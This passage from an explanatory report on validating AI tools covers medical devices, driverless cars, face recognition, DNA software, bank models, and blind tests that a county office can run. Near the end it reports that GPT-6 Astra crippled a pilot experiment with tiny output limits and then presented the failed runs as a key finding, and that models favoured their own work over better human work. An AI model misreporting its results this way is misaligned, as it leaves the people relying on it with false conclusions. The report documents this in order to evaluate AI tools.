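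The trial's main measure was interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* presents the difference as a reduction, but the rates amount to about 82 and 93 cancers, a gap that chance could easily produce. The researchers designed the trial to show that the new method was not worse by more than a set margin, here 20%, and it met that standard, which is called non-inferiority.

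Interval cancers take time to appear, so the researchers had to wait to learn which cancers each method had missed. They enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022 and published the final results in January 2026. The software was Transpara version 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*), and a clinic that buys Transpara now may well get a later version.

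### When a trial is worth the delay

Fosset and colleagues argue that conventional randomized trials are poorly suited to AI, because a model may be out of date before the trial ends. They recommend adaptive trials, which are adjusted as results arrive according to rules set in advance, and pragmatic trials, which take place in ordinary practice. They also accept that monitoring alone cannot show whether a tool caused an improvement, because it lacks a comparison group.

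Whether the county should wait for a trial depends on how likely the tool is to work, how long the county would use it and how easily it could cancel. Suppose the tool costs the equivalent of 500 staff hours a year and saves 900 hours a year if it works and none if it doesn't. A trial takes 150 staff hours, delays adoption by three months and correctly shows whether the tool works. The table shows the average net gain in staff hours.

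| Situation | Adopt now | Run a trial first |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year contract, 60% chance that the tool works | 120 | 510 |
| Three-year contract, 95% chance that it works | 1,065 | 895 |
| 60% chance, but the county can cancel after three months | 670 | 510 |
| 60% chance, but the tool becomes obsolete after one year | 40 | 30 |

A trial is clearly worthwhile only in the first situation. In the third, the right to cancel is worth more than the trial, provided the county can tell within three months that the tool is not working. Asking the staff may not be enough to find out, since Colorado's adjudicators liked an assistant that saved them no measurable time. The table leaves out harm to applicants. If a bad tool could cause people to lose their aid, a trial may be justified even when it takes more staff time than it saves.

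The county can make a trial cheaper by building it into the rollout, because the main extra cost is then measuring the results. If it can train only a few clerks each month, it can draw lots to decide who goes first and compare the trained clerks with those still waiting.

The findings from a finished trial can still be useful after the system is updated. The county can run the new version on the files it saved during the silent trial. If the new version is at least as accurate and flags mostly the same files, the finished trial's findings about the clerks' behaviour probably still apply. But if the new version also writes to applicants without waiting for a clerk, those findings no longer reflect how the office works, and the county needs a new pilot.

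## How medicine, driving, face recognition, courts and banks validate AI

The county has had to choose its own thresholds, test files and trial. In medicine, driving, face recognition, the courts and banking, regulators, judges or long custom have already settled some of those choices, in very different ways. A US hospital can buy diagnostic software that its maker has tested only on stored scans, whereas new UN rules require the maker of a driverless car to test it in simulation, on a track and on the road.

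### Medicine: similarity to an existing device

The maker of a diagnostic tool claims that the tool finds or measures something in patients, and its output is compared with a reference answer from specialists, a biopsy or a later diagnosis. Nearly all AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The maker runs the tests, and the FDA reviews the results.

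Equivalence sets no fixed minimum, unlike the county's 90%. Suppose each new device could be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate. If the first device caught 94% of cases, the fifth one after it could catch as few as 84%. The FDA might well object before then, but comparing each device with its predicate would not by itself prevent the decline.

Clearance also does not require prospective testing, in which researchers enrol patients and follow their outcomes. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records as of November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. (A recall can be a software correction that leaves the product on the market.) About 43% of the recalls came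 within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared this way.

The 43% may overstate how concentrated recalls are in the first year, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. The study's survival analysis allows for this by counting, at each age, only the devices that researchers could still observe. It found that 96.6% of devices had no recall in their first year, 93.5% had none in three years and 91.8% had none in five. The rate of first recalls therefore did fall with age, from about 3.4% of devices in the first year to about 1.5% a year over the next two and less than 1% a year after that.

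Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. Among recalled devices, those without validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about two for the others. This association doesn't show that missing validation caused the recalls. Lee and colleagues relied on public summaries, and some companies may have run studies that aren't in them. Sales could matter too, since people have more chances to notice a fault in a widely used device. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls.

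Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the lack of clinical testing was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". That may be right, but the study cannot establish it. A stronger test would be to check, for each recalled device, whether a clinical study would have exposed the fault. It probably would have exposed many of the diagnostic errors, but probably not the physical hazards behind 14 of the recalls.

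A significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new submission, which suits software badly. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA agree to a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker lists the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass and the risks involved. The maker can then release any listed change that passes its tests without a new submission. A plan might allow retraining on images from a new make of scanner if sensitivity stays above 90% on a fixed test set. Extending the tool to children would fall outside that plan.

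In effect, the plan is an acceptance rule for future versions. If the maker retrains the model 20 times and releases the version that scores highest on the fixed test set, luck will inflate that score, as it did for the tester who chose among ten prompts. Using fresh test cases for each release would prevent this.

Generative AI fits the system less well, because it produces free text, can serve many purposes and often runs on another company's foundation model (a general-purpose model). In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The comment period ended on October 19, and the rules remain undecided.

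In the paper's framework, risk rises as software directs users more strongly or acts by itself, and as the possible consequences of a wrong output become more serious, according to the law firm Covington (2026). A tool that suggests articles to a doctor would rank low on both measures, while one that adjusted insulin doses unaided would rank high on both.

The FDA describes a competency assessment for evaluating devices before sale. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* (2026) summarises it as benchmark testing of the device followed by clinical confirmation. The problems this assessment can detect depend largely on how the confirmation is done. In the Oxford experiment, chatbots working alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%. Doctors who only reviewed the chatbot's answers would miss that kind of gap.

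The FDA also asks about a master file, through which the developer of a foundation model could give the agency confidential information that device makers could rely on. This would help when even the company selling a device cannot see inside it. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its device is safe and effective.

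### Driving: miles, scenarios and a safety case

The usual claim for a driverless car is that it is safer than a human driver. Serious crashes are hard to hide and fairly easy to count, so the reference answer is less of a problem than in medicine. But deaths are rare even when humans drive, which makes the claim hard to validate.

RAND, a US research organisation, worked out the consequences in 2016. US drivers travelled nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A car that matched this rate would have a chance of 1 − 0.0000000109 of completing any given mile without a death. The earlier rule for faultless runs, with miles in place of cases, then gives the distance that the car must cover without a death to support a rate no worse than the human one:

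n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, since 1.96 ÷ √96 is 0.2. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles. Only 3.9 million miles without an injury would support a claim that the cars match the human rate, so evidence on injuries arrives years before evidence on deaths.

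The human death rate also changes. At the 2024 rate of about 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance falls to 250 million miles. All of these figures assume that the car stays the same and that its test miles resemble the miles it will drive in service. Developers update their software constantly, so the version that drove most of the test miles may be out of use by the time the fleet completes them.

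Simulation is much faster than testing on public roads. A developer records real drives, rebuilds them in software and varies details such as a pedestrian's speed, the width of a gap or the wetness of the road. Ten values for each of those three details give 1,000 versions of one event. Suppose the car hits the pedestrian in 20 of 10,000 simulated runs, and such an event occurs once every 100,000 miles. That implies one collision every 50 million miles. If the event is three times as common as assumed, collisions will be too. If the simulated tyres grip better than real ones, the figure may be worthless. The developer can check the simulator by staging some of the same events with a real car on a closed track. Neither method covers events that nobody thought to include.

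On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted two regulations for fully driverless systems, the first international ones according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, as in Europe, and the other is for countries where makers certify their own vehicles, as in the United States. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the maker must run virtual, track and real-world tests, operate a safety management system and monitor its vehicles after deployment. It must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The safety management system must be audited (UN News, 2026).

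Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft did not set a single performance figure. This makes sense because a figure for deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles to check, and a fixed test encourages makers to design for the test, as Volkswagen did with emissions. But an authority then has to judge an argument written by the company seeking approval, and two authorities may judge it differently. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

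### Waymo's crash record and its freeway pause

Through June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven about 271 million miles in several US cities with nobody at the wheel, nearly the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies roughly 185 instead of about 1,025. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, Waymo gives a reduction of 95%, or 55 fewer, which implies about 3 instead of 58. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction would still be between about 85% and 99% if the human benchmark is right.

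At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, so the record is still slightly too short for RAND's simplest calculation. It is also not free of deaths if every crash counts regardless of fault. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

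The record has other limits. Waymo chose the human benchmark, which an earlier edition of its safety page described as a benchmark for surface streets. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT says that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw definitive conclusions from miles driven earlier.

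On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but continued driving on surface streets. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

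The 82% and the ban are compatible because freeway construction zones make up very few of Waymo's miles, so failures there barely affect the average, as with the county's handwritten files. Those failures could endanger road workers. The regulator did not have to wait for injuries to appear in the statistics, because driving into a closure is a failure even if nobody is there.

The episode also shows how hard updates are to validate. After similar incidents in May, Waymo paused freeway rides, made corrective changes, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. The cars then entered construction zones again. To return, Waymo has to show regulators that its vehicles can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A well-designed set of closures on a test track might provide that evidence, but another hundred million miles on city streets would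 not.

### Face recognition: error rates at a threshold

Face recognition has the most developed independent testing of the five fields. NIST has tested the software since 2000 and now tests it continuously, in a programme called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation since 2023. Developers submit compiled software, which NIST can run but not read. NIST runs it on images withheld from developers, such as visa and police booking photographs, and publishes the results under the developer's name. The records already show which photographs belong to the same person, so NIST can score millions of comparisons without anyone having to label them. Some records contain the wrong person's photograph, but these mistakes are rare enough to find and correct.

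Face recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches (two people taken for one) and more missed matches (one person taken for two). A claim of "99.9% accurate" therefore cannot be tested until the seller states the threshold and both error rates.

The number of faces the software searches also matters. An electronic passport gate compares a traveller with one photograph, so a false match rate of one in a million is very low. A police force that compared a suspect's picture with 10 million photographs at the same rate would get about ten wrong candidates per search. If the suspect's photograph was not in the collection, all the candidates would be wrong. Searches of large collections need a much stricter threshold, which means more missed matches.

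A single threshold can also produce different error rates in different groups. In 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST reported tests of 189 algorithms on about 18 million images of more than 8 million people. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia as for people from Eastern Europe. The differences varied greatly between algorithms. Many of those developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, and a few of the most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches. A buyer therefore needs results for the particular algorithm and version it is considering.

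Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, has tested live face recognition as police in London and South Wales use it. Its 2023 report found that the software recognised 89% of the people on a watchlist who walked past. With 10,000 faces on the list, it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. If 60,000 people passed a camera and five of them were on the list, police would get about ten false alerts and four or five correct ones. At the threshold tested, the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant, but at lower thresholds the software wrongly flagged a disproportionate number of Black people.

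The NPL also tested the older software that British police used to search the national database of custody photographs, and the government published the results in December 2025. At one of the lower thresholds, searches for people not in the database returned a wrong candidate for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. For Black women, the figure was 9.9%. The government said it had bought a new algorithm, which had shown no significant bias in independent tests.

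*The Guardian* reported that police leaders raised the threshold in 2024 after learning of the problem, but lowered it again when the share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. This drop does not measure how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the lost matches were presumably wrong. Police leaders would have needed to know how many matches were correct at each setting to compare the two fairly. The forces benefited from correct matches, but wrong ones mostly harmed the people they identified.

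None of these tests covers what a police officer does with a possible match. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, after software matched a poor image from a shop's camera to his old driving licence photograph. A high score on visa photographs would not have predicted this false match or stopped the police from acting on it. In 2024, the city agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face recognition lead alone.

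### Courts: validation when the truth is unknown

A trial court has to decide whether to hear the output of a system in one particular case, usually without any way to check whether that output is right. Software for DNA mixtures shows the difficulty well. A swab from a gun may contain DNA from three or four people, some of it too degraded to read. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele compare two explanations of the data and report a likelihood ratio:

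likelihood ratio = probability of the data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unknown person did instead

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times as probable under the first explanation as under the second. It is not the probability that the suspect contributed, which also depends on the other evidence. There is no correct ratio to look up, because two sound programs can use different assumptions about missing data and give different answers. In a New York murder case in 2016, the STRmix result supported a link to the defendant, while the TrueAllele result gave no statistical support for one. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not done its own validation of the program.

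Laboratories can still validate the software on mixtures they make from the DNA of known people. Contributors should get high ratios and non-contributors low ones. A stricter check uses the same mathematics as the auditor's betting score. If the program's probabilities are right, the average ratio among non-contributors is 1, so at most one in 1,000 of them can get a ratio of 1,000 or more. A laboratory that compared 100,000 non-contributors with a mixture should see no more than about 100 such ratios. If it saw 400, the program would be overstating the evidence.

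This check becomes impractical for the very large ratios that prosecutors often present. Testing a ratio of a billion directly would take several billion comparisons, so the laboratory has to simulate them or assume that what holds at 1,000 also holds at a billion. Results from simple mixtures also may not apply to complex ones. In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology accepted the method for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA, and asked for more evidence on mixtures outside those limits. A 2021 draft review by NIST concluded that too little validation data was public for outsiders to assess reliability.

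Defendants have therefore asked to see the source code. Developers answer that the code is a trade secret and that validation studies are a better guide to accuracy than reading the code, which for TrueAllele runs to about 170,000 lines. Tests do reveal common errors with less effort, but a fault that affects only unusual DNA mixtures could escape every study and still decide a case. In 2016, a defence expert who obtained the code of New York City's program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, found that it dropped some data from its calculations, which the city had not disclosed. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court ordered the developer of TrueAllele to give a defendant's experts access under confidentiality terms. Other courts have admitted such software on the strength of its validation studies alone.

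US federal courts assess expert evidence under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party presenting the evidence must show that it more likely than not rests on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule covers an expert who relies on AI, but it does not clearly cover a witness who only ran an AI program, such as one for face recognition. Proposed Rule 707 would have applied the same standards to AI output presented without an expert.

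In its report to the judiciary's Standing Committee, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) sets out a revised draft. Anyone offering such output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances other proof would do, such as convincing validation tests that showed a low error rate. The accompanying note would have judges consider whether:

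- the training data represent the population in the case;
- someone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances;
- parties independent of the developer have evaluated it;
- the opposing side has access to it, for example through a research licence.

The draft also says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. The party offering the result could overcome this by calling an expert to explain how the system was trained and present validation studies with a low error rate. Good testing could then replace an explanation of the result, provided that someone who understood the tests was there to answer questions about them.

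Proposed Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In public comments, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that unexamined AI evidence was already a problem, especially in criminal cases, while others saw no problem yet or thought the draft too broad. The Advisory Committee held the rule back in May 2026, and in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Standing Committee sent it back for further study. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the earliest the rule could take effect was more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium with technology experts for October, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The delay matters less for DNA software,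 because an expert normally presents the results and Rule 702 already applies.

Updates cause a particular problem in court. The relevant version is the one that produced the evidence, perhaps years before the trial, and the developer may have corrected it since. A defendant may reasonably ask whether the correction would have changed the old result. A laboratory that adopts a new version has to repeat the validation.

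### Banks: challenge from inside

Banks use models to estimate which borrowers will default, how much money they could lose in a crisis and which transactions look like fraud. For 15 years, US regulators' main guidance on checking these models was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter that called for validation by people who had not built the model and would not use it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced it on April 17, 2026. Two other federal bank regulators issued the same text.

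The new guidance keeps the central idea of effective challenge, in which experts critically examine a model, with enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. But under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than the bank's structure. This gives a bank more freedom to decide where its validators sit, but also makes it easier to leave validation close to the people who want the model approved, which the guidance recognises as a possible conflict of interest.

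Validation has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness** is a review of the model's design, assumptions and data. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, a comparison with other models may be more practical.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what later happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

Comparing a credit model's predictions with actual defaults is harder than it sounds, because borrowers tend to get into trouble together, such as when a factory closes or interest rates rise. Suppose a model predicts that 100 of 5,000 borrowers will default, and 130 do. If the defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be about 10, and a gap of 30 would be strong evidence that the model was wrong. With a correlation between borrowers of just 0.001, the standard deviation is about 24, and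 the same gap could easily be due to chance. Lenders also have to wait months or years for the outcomes, and have none for the applicants they refused.

Banks buy many of their models, and a vendor may withhold the code, data or method. The bank should still validate these models, itself or through an outside party, and monitor their results. Validation generally comes before first use. A bank that urgently needs a model may start using it sooner, but should limit that use or monitor the model more closely. How often the bank revalidates a model depends partly on how often and how much it changes.

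SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". These are two large gaps. The guidance covers a conventional credit-scoring model but leaves a chatbot that advises customers on loans to the bank's general risk management. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) says the regulators plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

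The definition of model risk covers the "potential for adverse financial consequences", such as losses and errors in financial statements. A bank loses a little interest when its model wrongly turns down a creditworthy applicant, so a model could do well under this definition while refusing many such people. Separate fair lending laws provide most of their protection.

### Why the fields differ

| | Medicine (US) | Driving | Face recognition | DNA software in court (US) | Banks (US) |
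|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | As safe and effective as a device already on sale | Safe enough for the road, often safer than people | Few false and missed matches at a given threshold | The likelihood ratio fairly states the strength of the evidence | Estimates are accurate enough for their use |
| Right answer | Specialists, biopsy or later diagnosis | Crashes, and behaviour in staged events | Identity in official records | Known contributors to laboratory mixtures | Later defaults, losses or confirmed fraud |
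| Who tests | The maker | The maker, with outside audits under UN rules | NIST, the NPL | Developers and crime laboratories, sometimes defence experts | The bank's own experts or consultants |
| Enough evidence | Equivalence to the predicate | A convincing safety case | No general pass mark | Reliability shown to be more likely than not | Depends on the model's importance |
| Who decides | The FDA | Vehicle authorities; in the US, also the maker | The buyer | The judge, then the jury | The bank, under supervision |
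| Updates | New clearance, or a plan agreed in advance | Monitoring after release, with permits open to restriction | New test of the new version | New validation by the laboratory | Further validation, depending on the change |

The harm an error can cause only partly explains why these fields validate AI differently. A missed cancer can kill, as a car crash can, yet the FDA clears many devices based on tests on stored cases. One reason is that a doctor usually reviews the software's output, whereas a driverless car has nobody on board to catch a mistake. This matters less if doctors defer to the software, and it doesn't apply if the software acts alone. Another reason is that clearance by equivalence dates from a 1976 law written for physical devices.

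The availability of true outcomes explains more of the difference between these fields, because a field that can learn less from outcomes needs to know more about how the system works. In face recognition, the right answers are easy to obtain and nearly complete, so one public laboratory can test hundreds of algorithms. Banks get outcomes late and have none for the applicants they refused, so they also review the model's design. Deaths on the road are too rare to wait for, so authorities accept an argument based on simulations, track tests and less serious crashes. Disputes over source code are fiercest in criminal trials, where the true answer may never be known.

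A bank that underestimates defaults loses its own money, so regulators can leave much of the checking to the bank. This reasoning doesn't apply when the harm falls on someone else, such as a refused applicant or a person the police wrongly identify. Courts have the most direct remedy, because the defendant can challenge the evidence before anyone relies on it. Patients and pedestrians can't challenge a system beforehand, so they depend on regulators to question it for them.

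A clerk can easily check the tool's answers by opening the file, so the county can build a secret test set like NIST's. But if the tool misses an incomplete application, the harm would fall on the applicant, who had no part in choosing the tool. Before the county sets its 90% threshold, it could show the proposed rule to a local legal aid office, whose clients' applications would be among the 10% of incomplete ones that the tool is allowed to miss.

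## Checks that people without technical training can make

A person needs no knowledge of AI to open an application and see whether it contains a pay slip. If someone in the office can recognise a right answer, a supervisor can run a small blind test with past cases and a spreadsheet. This test provides much weaker evidence than the full test with 300 incomplete files, but it takes only a few days and can show early that a seller's claim is badly wrong.

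### A small blind test

These steps are for the county's tool, but a head teacher could use them to check essay-marking software, with last year's essays in place of applications.

1. Write the claim in one sentence, with the result that would count against it. Someone who is not promoting the purchase should set the pass mark. Ho and colleagues recount that when a 1993 law made US federal agencies set goals and measure results, agencies learned to choose goals they could reliably meet.
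2. Draw past cases at random. List last year's applications, including those on paper, give each a random number in the spreadsheet, sort by that number and take the first 120. Keep the awkward ones.
3. Hide the known answers. Return each file to the state in which it arrived, without the clerk's letter or any document the applicant sent later, because either would give the answer away.
4. Have two people decide separately whether each file is complete, without seeing the tool's output. A third person settles disagreements.
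5. Run every file through the tool once, with the settings the office would use. The seller can explain how to operate the tool but should not choose files, adjust settings or repeat a run.
6. Count the errors, keeping missed incomplete files apart from false alarms.
7. Compare the tool's errors with those the clerks made on the same files last year.

At five minutes a file, step 4 takes each person ten hours.

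If the tool writes letters instead of raising flags, the two people can score a mix of its letters and clerks' letters, all in the same typeface and without names. Before reading any, they should agree on what a letter must contain. They should then count the letters they would send unchanged, because an average score can mislead. A tool that included nine of ten required points in every letter would average 90% without producing one letter that was ready to send.

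### When the tool is right on 110 of 120 files

Suppose the supervisor runs this test on the tool that the vendor calls 97% accurate, with these results.

| | Incomplete files caught, of 12 | Complete files left alone, of 108 | Right, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | 9 | 101 | 110 |
| The clerks, last year | 9 | 107 | 116 |
| Flagging nothing | 0 | 108 | 108 |

A tool that was right 97% of the time would average three or four errors in 120 files. It would make ten or more errors in only about one such test in 300, so the vendor's claim is in serious doubt for this office's applications.

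The supervisor cannot conclude that the vendor lied, since the 97% may be true of another county with clearer forms. The tool's true accuracy here is also uncertain, because a score of 110 out of 120 is compatible with anything from about 85% to 95%. The test includes too few incomplete files to show whether the tool meets the county's own threshold of 90% sensitivity. The tool missed three of the 12, but a tool that just met the threshold would miss three or more about one time in nine.

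The comparison is at best weak evidence that the clerks are more accurate than the tool. Both missed the same two files. The tool alone was wrong on eight others, and the clerks alone were wrong on two. If the tool and the clerks were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 11% of the time.

Before writing to the vendor, the supervisor should have someone recheck the ten apparent errors and a sample of the files the tool seemed to get right. If three of the ten turned out to be mistakes in the reference answers, and the recheck found no new errors, seven would remain. A tool with 97% accuracy would make seven or more errors in about 7% of such tests, so seven errors would be much weaker evidence against the claim than ten.

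The next table shows how many errors would put other claims in serious doubt. If the cases are random and unrelated, a tool as good as claimed would make that many errors or more in fewer than one test in 100.

| Claimed accuracy | 60 cases | 120 cases | 240 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 errors | 5 errors | 8 errors |
| 97% | 6 errors | 10 errors | 15 errors |
| 95% | 8 errors | 13 errors | 21 errors |
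| 90% | 13 errors | 21 errors | 36 errors |

A tool that makes nine or fewer errors on 120 files has not proved a claim of 97% accuracy. A tool that is right only 93% of the time would also make nine or fewer errors in about two out of three such tests, so a supervisor checking the 97% claim would usually have no strong reason to doubt it.

### What a buyer's own cases add

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. It also publishes an index that combines results from many benchmarks, so readers can compare the two. The group's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes a method any office could copy: choosing tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and checking again as AI improves.

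*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff scored the results against the list of requirements a human employee would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, although GPT-6 Astra ranked higher on the index.

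A buyer who looked only at the index would have preferred GPT-6 Astra in October, although the two leaders did equally well on Epoch's tasks. In November, the same buyer would have seen little difference between their newer versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. None of the six models tested in November met the employee standard.

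These tests are small. With 11 tasks, going from complete failure to complete success on one task moves the average by nine points. Research planning and chart design also have little in common with aid applications, so the county should not choose a model based on Epoch's results. But the results do give the county a reason to run its own test, even when two products have similar benchmark scores.

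Despite the score of 65%, Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. People who do such work are well placed to notice a mistake like that, just as a clerk is with a letter that asks for the wrong document.

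Testing can also identify tasks that are ready to hand over to a model. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Scoring should stay with people, though. In the November study, the models tended to prefer their own output to better human work, so an office should not use the model under test as one of its two scorers.

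Results like these go out of date quickly. The Remote Labor Index, for example, tests AI agents on real freelance projects, and human evaluators judge whether the work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index was released. By July 2026 the best result was 15.8%. An office that rejects a tool should keep the test files, because the next version may be worth testing.

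### Writing questions for a chatbot

An office that wants a chatbot to answer applicants' questions may have no past cases to test it with. Staff can write questions instead, preferably based on real calls and letters, and record each correct answer with the rule that supports it before anyone asks the chatbot.

Ponak's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* describes a 30-question test of AI models on SNAP, the US food benefit programme. Experts checked the questions, and every reference answer came line by line from federal regulations or official guidance. The small models tested, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, generally did well on basic matters such as income limits. They struggled with recent changes in the law, differences between federal and state rules, and complicated households, such as families whose members have different immigration statuses. Without the policy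 documents, GPT-4.1 Mini was right about 40% of the time.

Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the 40% doesn't indicate how well a current product would perform. The pattern can still help an office decide which questions to write. It could take a third of its questions from rules that changed in the past year and another third from households to which several rules apply, and report the score for each group separately. Thirty questions are enough to expose a very poor chatbot but too few to rank good ones. If each answer is marked right or wrong, a chatbot that scores 40% on 30 questions could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 25% to 58%.

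Published guides can suggest what else to try. In 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a draft starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It covers hallucination, undesirable content, disclosure of confidential data and vulnerability to malicious prompts. A manager could write ten questions under each heading, such as a request for another applicant's address under confidential data. Stanford HAI's web page *Government, Public Administration* lists *A Blueprint for Evaluating AI in Public Administration*, a brief for public agencies on AI tools in high-stakes public services, which Danielle Sutton, Vera Lummis and Daniel Ho published in November 2026.

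### Questions to ask before buying

The office should first ask whether it needs AI at all. CDT (2025), a brief from the Center for Democracy and Technology, sets out four steps for public administrators making that decision, which include comparing AI with other solutions. CPSAI's *AI Ready* (2024), a guide for US health and human services agencies, calls for a specific problem, data on what users need and evidence that users' feedback shaped the proposal. For example, a clearer application form might prevent more missing documents than the county's tool would find, and cost less.

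The questions for the seller extend the three that Salaudeen and colleagues ask about any claim.

| Question | Answer that should worry a buyer |
|---|---|
| What did you test, and whose cases did you use? | A score with no description of the cases |
| Which version earned that score, and is it the one we would get? | "You always get the latest version" |
| How many errors were misses, and how many were false alarms? | A single accuracy figure |
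| What kind of case does it handle worst? | "We haven't found one" |
| Can we test it on files that we choose, before we commit? | Only a demonstration with the seller's files |
| Who else uses it, and what did they measure? | Customers' names and praise, but no figures |
| Can we tell other buyers what we found? | Only with the seller's written permission |
| What happens if it fails our test, or gets worse after an update? | No refund and no way out of the contract |

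Some of these answers may have innocent explanations. A seller might keep its test files secret to protect other customers' privacy or to keep the files out of training data, but it can still describe them. A claim to have found no weak spot is harder to excuse. It usually means that nobody looked for one, since almost any system that makes errors makes more of them on some kinds of cases than on others.

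Well-known customers are weak evidence that a system works, since they may not have measured its performance. Ho and colleagues cite a leading US law firm that spent more than a year trying an AI assistant, apparently without rigorously measuring its effect on productivity. Awards are not much better evidence. According to Arnold Ventures, the assistant that saved Colorado's adjudicators no measurable time won an award for AI pilots, although the award may partly reflect how carefully the state evaluated the assistant.

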